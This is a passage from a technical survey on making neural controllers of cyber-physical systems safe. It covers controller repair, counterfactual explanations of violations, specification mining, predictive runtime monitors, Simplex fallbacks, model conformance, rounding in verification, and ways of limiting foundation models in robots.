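| Not proved, no failure found | 963 → 1,661 | 11 → 21 |
| Failure found | 896 → 166 | 523 → 410 |

The underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The method repaired 730 of the vehicle's 896 failing regions (81.4%) and 123 of the mountain car's 523 (23.5%). No proved region lost its proof in either case. The same search without protection repaired just as many regions for the vehicle, but nine proved regions lost their proof.

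A region counts as "repaired" here if all 100 sampled runs passed, so up to 3% of its starts may still fail. Verisig could prove only 173 of the vehicle's 2,000 regions after the repair. Repairing 123 of the mountain car's failing regions should have left 400, but the final count is 410. The repair must therefore have broken ten of the 11 regions that had shown no failure before but had no proof, which the method did not protect.

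This method does not explain the violation, because it adjusts the network's weights without identifying a cause. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, which keeps more of the causal information. It works on controllers that give one fixed command in each cell of the state space. When a reachable set touches the unsafe states, ReachECO looks for another command at the previous step. If no command avoids the violation, it goes back one more step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer.

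In the braking example, this search would find no safe command when the car is 20 m from the obstacle, so it would go back to about 30 m, where it would find one. That distance is an estimate of the last point at which a different command could have prevented the violation, which engineers often need to know. The actual point may be later because the reachable sets are over-approximations.

Different violations can require different commands in the same cell, so ReachECO collects all the constraints and looks for a table of commands that satisfies them together. The controller stays unchanged outside the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that a successful repair is sound for every run from the starting set, up to the time limit covered. They report successful repairs on cruise control, spacecraft docking and a two-dimensional car. An ordinary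 neural network doesn't give one fixed command per cell, so it would first have to be replaced by a controller that does.

### The smallest change that avoids the violation

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs or commands after which the run would have satisfied the requirement. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who judged "if A had happened, B would have happened" by whether B happens in the most similar possible worlds to ours where A happens. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) extends his theory to infinite sequences of events and outlines procedures for checking counterfactual statements on a trace.

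What counts as most similar depends on the choice of distance. The cruise control car with a constant command of +1 m/s² misses the distance rule by 1.3 m from the worst starting corner. It would have kept the rule with any one of these changes:

- a command of 0.91 m/s² instead of 1;
- a starting gap 1.4 m longer;
- a lead car that braked 0.14 m/s² less hard.

All three are correct, and there is no neutral way to compare metres with metres per second squared. But only the change of command points to a fault in the controller.

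*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that explains failures by changing the test inputs. DeCaF collects passing and failing inputs by simulated annealing, then trains a classifier to predict which inputs pass. For each failing input, it looks for a similar one that the classifier predicts will pass, and checks it in the simulator. It also fits a simple rule to the changed inputs that pass. In one example with the cruise control car, the rule is that the lead car's acceleration stays at or above −0.5 m/s² for the first five seconds. This rule describes when the cruise control car is safe, but its driver can't control the lead car's acceleration.

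They tried DeCaF on 402 failing inputs for a car's transmission, a cruise control system and five cars in a row. The table shows three of the six versions:

| Search method | Classifier | Failures corrected | Necessity | Sufficiency | Rule holds on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing input | M5 model tree | 82% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Genetic algorithm | Random forest | 70% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 69% |
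| Random changes | Random forest | 46% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 89% |

Ghazal and colleagues measured necessity by restoring each changed input signal in turn and checking whether the violation returned. They measured sufficiency by keeping the changed values and replacing all the others with random ones.

The changes are described as minimal, necessary and sufficient, but the scores only partly support this. The version that corrected the most failures changed every value of the input for the transmission and cruise control systems, which left nothing to randomise in the sufficiency test. Replacing the whole input shows little more than that a different input would have avoided the failure. For the five cars, this version's necessity score was only 0.13. All versions scored a perfect 1 for necessity on cruise control. The paper's example suggests that the lead car's acceleration is the only input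 to that system. If so, the score means little, because restoring the only changed signal recreates the original failing test.

One published DeCaF correction also includes changes that seem irrelevant. The transmission's engine speed must stay below 4,750 rpm, and the failing run exceeds this within ten seconds. The correction lowers the throttle at the start, but also changes the brake from about second 17 and the throttle from about second 36. If the requirement covers only the first ten seconds, as it does in the falsification competition, those later changes can't have helped to meet it.

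*Safety Monitor and Counterfactual Explanations for Learning-Enabled CPS* (Dong, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Virginia, explains a violation by searching for actions that would have led to a better outcome. The search starts from a run of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and the alternative sequence of actions must comply with given policies. An extension adds temporal logic requirements to the reward that guides the search. The case studies come from healthcare and autonomous systems.

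Suppose an insulin pump let a patient's blood sugar rise too high. A search that only tries to lower it might suggest a dose that would make it dangerously low two hours later. A requirement with both an upper and a lower limit would penalise that suggestion. As when training a controller, the reward only encourages counterfactual runs that are consistent with the safety requirements, though Dong writes that the extension ensures this consistency. Evaluating the formula on each suggested run would show, with little computation, whether it meets the requirements.

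### Learning a rule that separates good runs from bad

Specification mining searches for a formula that holds on good runs and fails on bad ones. The simplest version starts from a template with unknown numbers, such as c in always[0,5] (m ≥ c). Suppose the lowest margins of three good runs are 9, 12 and 15 m, and those of three bad runs are −3, 2 and 5 m. Any c above 5 and up to 9 separates the two groups, and c = 7 is farthest from the nearest run in either group.

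With good runs alone, c = −100 would fit as well as c = 9, so the method also needs a criterion that favors tight rules. If the template has two unknowns, as in eventually[0,T] (m ≥ c), there may be no single tightest rule. For example, if a run reaches 10 m by second 2 and 15 m by second 4, the rule with T = 2 and c = 10 and the rule with T = 4 and c = 15 both fit, and neither implies the other.

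If nobody knows the template, the program must also search for the formula's structure. With three predicates and six operators (not, and, or, always, eventually, until), there are 324 formulas with four symbols and about 49 million with ten, before choosing any thresholds or time limits. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved in 2021 that finding small formulas from examples is NP-complete for many fragments of linear temporal logic, so no known method is fast in every case.

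Many tools give the problem to a solver instead of trying formulas one by one. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes the usual encoding. Yes-or-no variables record which symbol stands at each position of the formula, how the positions connect, and whether each part of the formula holds at each step of each run. Constraints make these choices consistent with the labels, and the tool looks for the smallest formula that fits.

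One method learns formulas from faulty recordings. It assumes that at most k entries of a recorded trace are wrong, and requires the formula to fit at least one of the possible corrected traces. Three propositions recorded over 50 steps make 150 entries, so allowing up to two errors gives 11,326 possible traces for a single recording. The formulas learned from uncertain traces were reportedly closer to the true ones than those learned by earlier methods. However, a larger k makes it easier for a wrong formula to fit, so the method depends on a realistic limit on the errors.

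*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns STL formulas by gradient descent. A formula classifies a run as good if its robustness value for that run is positive. The method scores each pair of run and label by whether this value is far enough on the right side of zero for that label, too close to zero, or clearly on the wrong side. Conformal prediction then uses the scores to give each new run a set of labels ("good", "bad", or both) that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Training uses a smooth version of this procedure so that the formula gives a single correct label as often as possible.

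They tested it on 2,000 simulated runs of a robot arm for each of two tasks. In one, the arm had to put a block into a basket without violating a constraint. The learned formula was

always[17,19] (99.86 < x < 147.14 and 59.64 < y < 89.97)

so the block must be inside a box for the last three time steps. It misclassified 0.5% of the test runs, compared with 1.25% for the same kind of formula trained without the conformal step. In the other task, the arm had to put block A into the basket and then block B. The error rate was 2.2%, compared with 5.4%.

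The formula for the two-block task only requires block A to stay inside a box from step 24 to step 38, and doesn't mention block B. Li and colleagues call the formula simplified but sufficient, and it is sufficient for classifying runs like those in their data. But it is wrong as a specification, because a robot that placed block A and then stopped would satisfy it. Training a controller to satisfy this formula would not require it to pick up block B. The conformal guarantee doesn't protect against this, because it concerns the labels of new runs from the same distribution, not whether the formula expresses the task.

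### Do the explanations help engineers?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the violation. An engineer can largely test this in simulation by replaying a counterfactual, undoing its changes one at a time, or drawing new inputs that obey a learned rule and counting how many pass. When DeCaF used the nearest passing input and a model tree, 43% of the new inputs that obeyed its rules for cruise control still led to violations. Checking an implicant requires no simulation, because a program can check directly that the listed facts make the formula false.

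A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it, as the list of 153 table entries shows. There is much less evidence that explanations are useful than that they are faithful. Ghazal and colleagues generated sentences such as "Input throttle at time [50-100s] changed from 0.2 to 0.8", read all of them, and judged them meaningful and consistent with the counterfactuals. This shows that the wording is accurate, but the people who built a tool are poor judges of whether it helps others. Lu and colleagues measured whether repaired runs pass, and Li and colleagues measured classification errors. None of these three evaluations tested whether engineers found faults faster with the explanations.

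To test directly whether explanations help, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same failing runs, provide explanations to only one group, and count how many engineers in each find the fault and correct it without breaking other runs. If explanations raised the success rate from 50% to 70%, a study would need about 93 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison group should also get the plain trace with the failing moment marked, since this takes almost no computation and may already provide much of the benefit.

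The same test would suit explanations written by language models, but their claims should also be checked against the trace. DeCaF's sentences report only the changed signal, time and values, so a program can compare them with the counterfactual. Free text can add a plausible reason that nothing in the trace supports, and readers may find such text more convincing because it reads well.

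## What can be checked while the system is running?

Explaining a violation starts from a finished run. During the run, there may still be time to prevent the violation, but the requirement covers a period that is not over yet. A monitor is a program that follows the run and works out what the readings so far imply about the requirement. Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a trusted controller that takes over when danger is near.

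### Judging an unfinished run

Partway through a run, a monitor can compute an interval that contains the final robustness value, but not the value itself. In the earlier run, the margins at seconds 0 to 5 were 30, 22, 14, 9, 11 and 16 metres, and the distance rule was always[0,5] (m ≥ 0). After three seconds, the lowest margin so far is 9. Later readings can lower this minimum but not raise it, so the final value is at most 9. If nothing limits the future margins, the interval has no lower bound.

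A physical limit on how fast the margin can change gives the interval a lower bound. If that limit is 10 m/s, the margin can fall by at most 20 metres in the remaining two seconds, so the final value lies between −11 and 9. The table covers the whole run, counting only the readings at whole seconds.

| Second | Reading (m) | Interval without a limit | Interval with a limit of 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
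| 0 | 30 | −∞ to 30 | −20 to 30 |
| 1 | 22 | −∞ to 22 | −18 to 22 |
| 2 | 14 | −∞ to 14 | −16 to 14 |
| 3 | 9 | −∞ to 9 | −11 to 9 |
| 4 | 11 | −∞ to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 9 |

With the limit, the monitor can confirm the rule at second 4. Without it, the monitor could still report a violation as soon as one happened, but could confirm the rule only at the end of the run. The monitor can confirm an "eventually" rule as soon as it is met, but can report a violation only at the deadline.

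For compound formulas, the monitor combines the intervals in the same way that a reachability tool combines its bounds. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a patient's blood glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL. The forecast range is 60 to 80 at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one. Subtracting 70 gives the intervals [−10, 10] and [−30, −5], so the value of the "always" formula lies in [−30, −5], which means that even in the best case the glucose falls 5 mg/dL too low.

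In the cruise control run, the lower end stays below zero until second 4, although the car obeys the rule throughout. A monitor that warned whenever a violation was physically possible would therefore warn during most of a safe run.

### Forecasting the rest of the run

A predictive monitor replaces the physical worst case with a forecast and a bound on the forecast's error. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, do this as follows:

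1. Train a network to forecast the remaining states from those observed so far.
2. Interrupt each calibration run at the same moment, and compute the forecast robustness value minus the actual one. A positive difference means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Use conformal prediction to turn these differences into a number C that a new run's difference stays below with, say, 95% probability.
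4. During operation, subtract C from the forecast value and warn if the result is zero or less.

Suppose that after second 3 the network forecasts margins of 8 and 10 metres, so the forecast value is 8. If C is 5, the true value is at least 3 with 95% probability, and the monitor gives no warning. If C is 10, the lower bound is −2, and the monitor gives a warning.

A second version of the method bounds the error of every forecast state, then computes the worst case of the formula within those bounds. Engineers can then see which part of the requirement is at risk. However, this version needs far more data because it divides the permitted failure probability among all future steps. For a 5% failure probability divided among 200 steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19.

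Using 5,680 calibration runs, Lindemann and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated F-16 that must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The forecast error stayed below C in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the 95% target. They also tested the direct version on two neural lane-keeping controllers in the CARLA driving simulator, with two requirements each and 200 calibration runs. The error stayed below C in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, within the variation expected from samples of this size. In each set of 100 runs, at most two violated the requirement after the monitor had judged them safe.

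These figures don't show how many violations the monitor would catch. Suppose 2% of runs violate the requirement, and the forecast is accurate on safe runs but far too optimistic on every violating one. The error is then small in 98% of runs, so the 95% guarantee holds even though the monitor misses every violation. The guarantee also covers only a single check at a preset moment. For ten checks during a run, it ensures only that the chance of at least one excessive error is at most 50%. Lindemann and colleagues do not report how many warnings were false or how early they came.

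The monitor in Dong's Virginia dissertation uses a different kind of forecast range, which the 2024 paper describes in detail. Dong and colleagues run a forecasting network many times, each time leaving out a random selection of its connections, and take the spread of the forecasts at each step as the range. They choose the method of leaving out connections that gives ranges close to the true readings and robustness values on the correct side of zero. Unlike a conformal bound, such a range is not guaranteed to contain the true reading as often as its stated confidence implies.

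Dong and colleagues' insulin controller responds to the size of a predicted violation, not just to a warning that one is predicted. It stops the background insulin if the predicted glucose range reaches below 50 mg/dL and cuts it to 80% if the range reaches between 50 and 70. It raises the dose to 120% if the range reaches above 180 and to 150% if it reaches above 250. The controller checks for low glucose first, so it stops the insulin when a very uncertain forecast spans 45 to 260. Dong and colleagues report better safety for simulated patients and in a driving simulator.

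### When the conditions change

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies robust conformal prediction to monitoring, so its guarantee covers only shifts up to a stated size. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) examined larger shifts in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They estimated a total variation distance above 0.1 in every setting, which is too large for that method to provide a 90% guarantee.

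Their monitor adjusts its bound during operation. It aims for a miss rate δ of 10%, where a miss means that the forecast error exceeded the bound, but it calculates each bound with a working value δₜ. Once the true outcome of an earlier forecast is available, it applies the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.005. Each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next bound, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two effects balance when there is one miss for every nine successes, whatever the data look like.

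The matching theorem limits the average miss rate over T steps to 10% plus 21/T. That limit is about 20% for a run of 200 steps and comes within one percentage point of the 10% target after 2,100 steps. The theorem limits only the average, so misses can still cluster at the most dangerous moments. After about 22 misses in a row, δₜ reaches zero, the bound becomes infinite and the monitor warns constantly.

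Lin and colleagues also retrain the forecaster on runs that it predicted badly. The table gives their results for a simulated small car that steers through corridors after losing five of its 21 laser rays, and for a race car that trained with one other car on the track and then met up to five others. Both monitors looked five steps ahead, so the longest possible warning is five steps.

| Monitor | Corridor: violations caught | Corridor: warnings correct | Corridor: steps of warning | Race: violations caught | Race: warnings correct | Race: steps of warning |
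|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Fixed conformal bound | 56% | 85% | 3.1 | 90% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Adaptive bound | 56% | 92% | 3.1 | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Adaptive bound and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

In the corridor, the adaptive bound caught no more violations than the fixed one, and nearly all of the improvement came from retraining. Retraining helps only after the system has operated in the new conditions and made bad forecasts there. The improvement came with more false warnings, about one in four in the corridor and two in five on the race track.

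The missing laser rays affected only the controller. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and the obstacles. A monitor that relied on the same damaged sensor could be wrong at the same time as the controller.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's inputs resemble its training data. Cai and Koutsoukos developed one for camera images in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on familiar pictures and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The p-value of a new picture is the share of calibration pictures with a rebuilding error at least as high.

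One small p-value is weak evidence, because about one familiar picture in a hundred has a p-value of 0.01 or less. The detector therefore combines several pictures by multiplying together a factor of ε · p^(ε−1) for each one, where ε is between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which averages 1 over familiar pictures because their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.7, and a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. Ten p-values of 0.01 therefore give a product of about ten million. The full method averages this product over all ε between 0 and 1.

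One version of the detector gets its p-values from several random reconstructions of the same picture. The other version uses a network that maps familiar pictures close to a central point. It scores each picture by its distance from that point and combines the results for the latest pictures.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both on a simulated emergency brake whose training data contained only light rain. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in training. Depending on the settings, the detectors missed none of these 92 runs and raised a false alarm in zero to two of the other 108. The average delay was 12 to 21 pictures, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. A car at 95 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short average delay, apparently on the same runs, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

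The detector must also keep up with the camera, which delivered a new picture every 50 milliseconds. The distance-based version took about 2 milliseconds per picture, but the autoencoder version took 75 with 20 reconstructions. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) tune the image preprocessing and numerical precision of such detectors so that they run fast enough on small onboard computers.

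Results on real photographs were less clear. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a test on airport pictures in which the detector, trained on aircraft and ground vehicles, had to recognise people as unfamiliar. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, so a random unfamiliar picture scored higher than a random familiar one about 85% of the time.

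An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. In a second simulation, Cai and Koutsoukos used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. Their detectors flagged all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Many settings produced runs very unlike those in training, yet the robustness value stayed high because the controller still balanced the pole. Koutsoukos describes a refinement that multiplies the rebuilding error by a map of the image areas that influence the network's output, so that irrelevant details count for less.

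Familiar inputs can also lead to violations. The faulty cruise controller that always commands +1 m/s² breaks the distance rule from ordinary starting states, and no detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise an alarm.

### Handing control to a fallback

Zheng and colleagues base their runtime layer on the Simplex arrangement, in which a learned controller normally operates the system and a verified safe controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. The safe response can be as simple as stopping, as in DARPA's taxiing demonstration.

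The handover must begin while the fallback can still prevent a violation. Let S be a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the fallback is in control. Checking that the current state lies in S is not enough, because the learned controller keeps control until the handover is complete. Let T be the longest time from a successful check until the fallback takes effect if the next check fails. It includes the interval between checks, the detection delay and the response time of the brakes or motors. The learned controller may stay in control only while

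every state that the system could reach within T, under any command, lies in S.

The system is then still in S when the fallback takes over, whatever the network did in the meantime.

Take the earlier emergency-braking example, with a speed v of 20 m/s, a required gap of 5 m and a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s². The learned controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before the handover. The distance d must then satisfy

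d ≥ 5 + vT + T² + (v + 2T)²/16

where vT + T² is the distance covered during the delay and the last term is the braking distance.

| Delay T (s) | Distance at which the handover must begin (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 56 |

The condition requires the detector's longest delay, so its average delay is not enough. A predictive monitor must also warn early enough for the car to stop. At ten steps per second, a five-step warning comes half a second before the violation, but this car needs 2.5 seconds.

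As with a perception contract, the proof doesn't involve the network, so the network may keep learning. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the monitor's calculation of S and of the states reachable within T. That calculation needs a model of the plant and a bound on the sensor error. If the distance reading could be 3 m too long, each distance in the table grows by 3 m. A fallback that steers by the same camera as the network gives little protection when the camera fails.

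### Correcting single commands

Like BarrierNet's final layer, a safety filter changes a command only as much as a barrier condition requires, but engineers can add it to a finished controller. In the braking example, let

h = d − 5 − v²/16

which is the distance left over after full braking. The barrier condition h′ ≥ −h then limits the commanded acceleration u to

u ≤ 8 · (h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, the filter limits acceleration to at most +4 m/s² when the obstacle is 60 m away, 0 at 50 m, −2 at 45 m and −8 at 30 m. As the car approaches, the filter first prevents it from speeding up and then brakes gently. A Simplex monitor with a half-second delay does not override the network until the obstacle is 43 m away, and then it brakes fully. As long as h is at least zero, the filter never requires more braking than the car can deliver.

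This calculation assumes immediate braking and exact values of d and v. To allow for a delay or sensor error, the filter has to use a smaller h, so it intervenes earlier. A filter also protects only against the dangers its barrier describes, so this one would not stop the network from steering into the next lane.

### The cost of needless interventions

A false warning can make an otherwise safe run worse. An emergency stop on a motorway endangers the cars behind, and a robot that keeps stopping does little work. If the system switches back too soon, it may alternate rapidly between its two controllers. Engineers can avoid this by returning control only at a larger margin, for instance at 60 m if the handover begins at 43 m.

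The rarer real danger is, the larger the share of warnings that are false. The best rain detectors raised no false alarms in 108 familiar runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if one drive in a thousand were dangerous, a detector could cause about 27 needless interventions for each useful one. On Lin and colleagues' race track, 59% of warnings were correct, but that share would be lower on a road with fewer collisions.

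Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but delays correct warnings, and each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 2.5 m to the distance at which the braking car must hand over control. The aircraft, driving, racing and insulin experiments all took place in simulators, so they don't show how often a monitor would unnecessarily interrupt a real vehicle or a patient's treatment.

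## Do the guarantees hold outside the model?

A proof about the cruise control car covers a few equations, a network file and one inequality. A real car also has worn brakes, a processor that sometimes runs late, and passengers who want more than the inequality requires. The proof applies to the real car only if someone shows that these differences are too small to matter.

### The equations of motion

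Some models don't describe any real machine. In the airplane benchmark of the 2026 ARCH-COMP contest, the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and the aerodynamic forces are part of the control input. Sasaki and colleagues use the benchmark to compare tools, which doesn't require a realistic aircraft, but the results don't apply to a real one.

A realistic equation can also change when a program simplifies it. For discrete-time versions of the benchmarks, the contest uses the forward Euler rule, which adds the current rate of change times the step length to the state:

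x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) · Δt

If x′ = x and x starts at 1, the true value after one second is 2.72. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 seconds give only 2.59. A discrete-time proof that x stays below 2.6 during that second would hold for the Euler model but not for the original equation.

Conformance testing measures how far a model is from the machine. For a closed loop, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. Run the machine from a known starting state and record its trace.
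2. Simulate the model from the same state.
3. Find the largest difference in any variable at any time.
4. Repeat from many starting states.

A guarantee with a positive robustness value can still hold if the real system differs from the model by a limited amount. If the positions and the follower's speed each differ by at most e, the margin in the distance rule differs by at most 3.4e. In the model, the follower that holds its speed has 15.2 m to spare. If e is 1 (1 m for positions and 1 m/s for speed), the real car still has at least 15.2 − 3.4 = 11.8 m to spare. The follower with a constant command of +0.9 m/s² has only 0.3 m to spare, so its model must be accurate to about 9 cm and 9 cm/s. This is about fifty times the accuracy needed in the proof for the follower that holds its speed.

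The tests measure e only on the recorded runs. If the runs are exchangeable, the largest difference in 99 runs bounds the difference in a new run with 99% probability, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. The guarantee for the machine is therefore probabilistic, even though the proof about the model covers every run. If all the tests took place on dry roads, the guarantee doesn't apply to wet ones.

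Comparing traces moment by moment can exaggerate the effect of small delays. Suppose the model brakes at 8 m/s² from second 2 and the car does so from second 2.1. Their accelerations differ by 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second, although the runs are otherwise almost the same. Some definitions of conformance therefore allow a small shift in time as well as a difference in value. The model then has to meet its deadlines early enough that the car still meets them after such a shift.

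Differences also grow during a run. An acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² moves the car by 1.25 m in five seconds but by 180 m in a minute. For long horizons, it is better to include the error in the model as a disturbance w and prove the requirement again. The one-variable plant from the section on barrier certificates becomes

x′ = −x + u + w

with the network's output u between −0.5 and 0.5. At |x| = 1.5, the plant pulls the state inwards at a rate of 1.5, and the network can oppose this by at most 0.5. The barrier therefore holds for any disturbance smaller than 1, with no time limit. To measure w, engineers compare the machine's actual rate of change with −x + u.

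Zheng and colleagues make conformance-based testing one of the three main parts of their October 2026 proposal. They want testing and proof to inform each other, so a test result that contradicts a model leads to a better one.

### The controller's clock

Two loops with the same plant and network can give opposite results if their timing differs. In ARCH-COMP's single pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and must be between 0 and 1 radian from upright from 0.5 to 1 second. The network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this loop meets the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, so it analysed a different loop. It found a run in which the pendulum is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second. All four results can therefore be correct.

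A controller that holds each command between updates can meet a requirement that a continuous controller fails, because a held command can move the state further. Take the plant x′ = u with the controller u = −x, starting from x = 1, and require x to be at most 0.3 after one second. With continuous control, x falls only to 0.37, so the requirement fails. If the controller updates every 0.5 seconds, it keeps pushing at the old rate between updates, so x falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, and the requirement holds. Holding commands for too long makes x overshoot. With an update every 3 seconds, x goes from 1 to −2 to 4. Sasaki and colleagues don't explain why the pendulum fails under continuous control, but it may be for a similar reason.

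On the Attitude Control benchmark, immrax's timing reportedly also changed the outcome. The effect is unclear, though, because immrax's results table lists the benchmark as falsified, while the accompanying text describes it as verified by immrax.

A real controller's timing is also irregular, because the processor has other work. A proof can allow for this by covering a range of periods. In the small example, if each period lasts between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, x is at most 0.29 after one second whatever the order of the periods, so the requirement still holds. This calculation assumes that each command takes effect as soon as the controller reads the state. For a real system, the proof would also need a bound on the delay between the reading and the command.

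### Rounding and translation

Computers round most of the numbers they calculate, so the order of operations can change a result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working out 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting one large number from the other first gives 1.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that verification often treats a network's numbers as exact real numbers, while the implementation rounds them. Tools also usually check a translation of the network into a common file format, ONNX, instead of the program that will run. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation for convolution, a standard operation in image networks, contained a single sentence on the calculation.

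Rounding created a problem for VNN-COMP, the competition for verifying neural networks in isolation. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output must not exceed 1. One tool could prove that the network meets this requirement, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, another could submit the input 1.0001 as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

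For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule. The input must now obey its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the requirement with no tolerance applied, the violation counts, and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement, the tool that found the input gets full points, but other tools lose nothing. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so the result for cases extremely close to the boundary can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

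Rounding errors are far too small to matter when a car has 15 m to spare, but they matter more when a network chooses between options. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a network scores nine advisories, and the pilot gets the one with the highest score. If two scores are almost equal, different rounding can change the advisory. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory can have the highest score. If it also proved that this score exceeds the others by more than the largest rounding error, the result would hold for the real program.

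Errors can also arise in the code around the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call the gap between the quantities in a larger system and the lists of numbers that a network reads and returns the "embedding gap". In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, for example, the program has to subtract 20 from each network output to get the command. A proof about the network alone would not reveal that this step was missing.

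Units can cause the same kind of error. Sasaki and colleagues describe one VerticalCAS advisory as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound. They presumably mean feet per minute, since 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second and the aircraft starts with vertical speeds of 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second. The pilot in the model stops accelerating once the aircraft complies, so if a tool's program used the figure as written, the pilot would keep accelerating until the end of the run.

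### What the formula leaves out

Manganaris and colleagues note that formal methods aim to make systems behave "as desired", but that this phrase is ambiguous until someone formalises it. The formula can omit something people took for granted. For example, the quadrotor benchmark requires only that the vehicle settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. It doesn't limit sideways movement, so a quadrotor that settled in that range while drifting into a wall would pass.

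Engineers can look for such omissions by searching for runs that satisfy the formula but have extreme values of a quantity that isn't in the formula, such as the distance travelled sideways. A reviewer then has to decide whether those runs are acceptable.

This review becomes more important if software writes the proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on formal verification, Ammann (2026) argues that trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also notes that a specification can contain a social choice, such as how much risk is acceptable, and that the people affected should have a say in it.

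### Tests on machines and certification

Most of the experiments in the preceding sections took place in simulators. Engineers could test a reachability result on a physical machine by recording runs and counting how many leave the predicted set. If 59 independent runs all stayed inside, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of runs under the same conditions would leave it. Recording how close each run came to the edge of the set would also show how much of the predicted margin remained in practice.

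Formal proofs about conventional software have held up on real vehicles. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. But this result doesn't test the models of friction, wind or camera images that a learned controller's guarantee may depend on.

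Certification requires evidence about the actual system that will operate. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that lets proofs replace some tests. But applicants must describe and justify the assumptions behind each proof, including those about the computer that will run the software. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as a sensing system misjudging a scene.

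A regulator also needs to know that the proof applies to the exact version of the system being assessed. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem when the regulator didn't do the verification. A digital fingerprint of the network file can show that the weights are the same, but not that the brakes match the model. Retraining changes the weights, so even a small update can require a new proof. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to update the assumptions and requirements for each component together with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. They list certification over a system's lifetime as an open research problem.

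### Foundation models in robots and vehicles

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks. One type, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in words and returns actions for a robot. A requirement such as "stay 1 m from people" refers to people and distances, but the model's input is pixels and its internal values have no fixed meaning.

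Zheng and colleagues say that verifying large foundation models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification. They propose limiting what such a model does in the system, so that engineers can verify the parts around it:

1. The foundation model turns sensor data into a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects with their properties and relations, such as "pedestrian, 12 m ahead, moving left".
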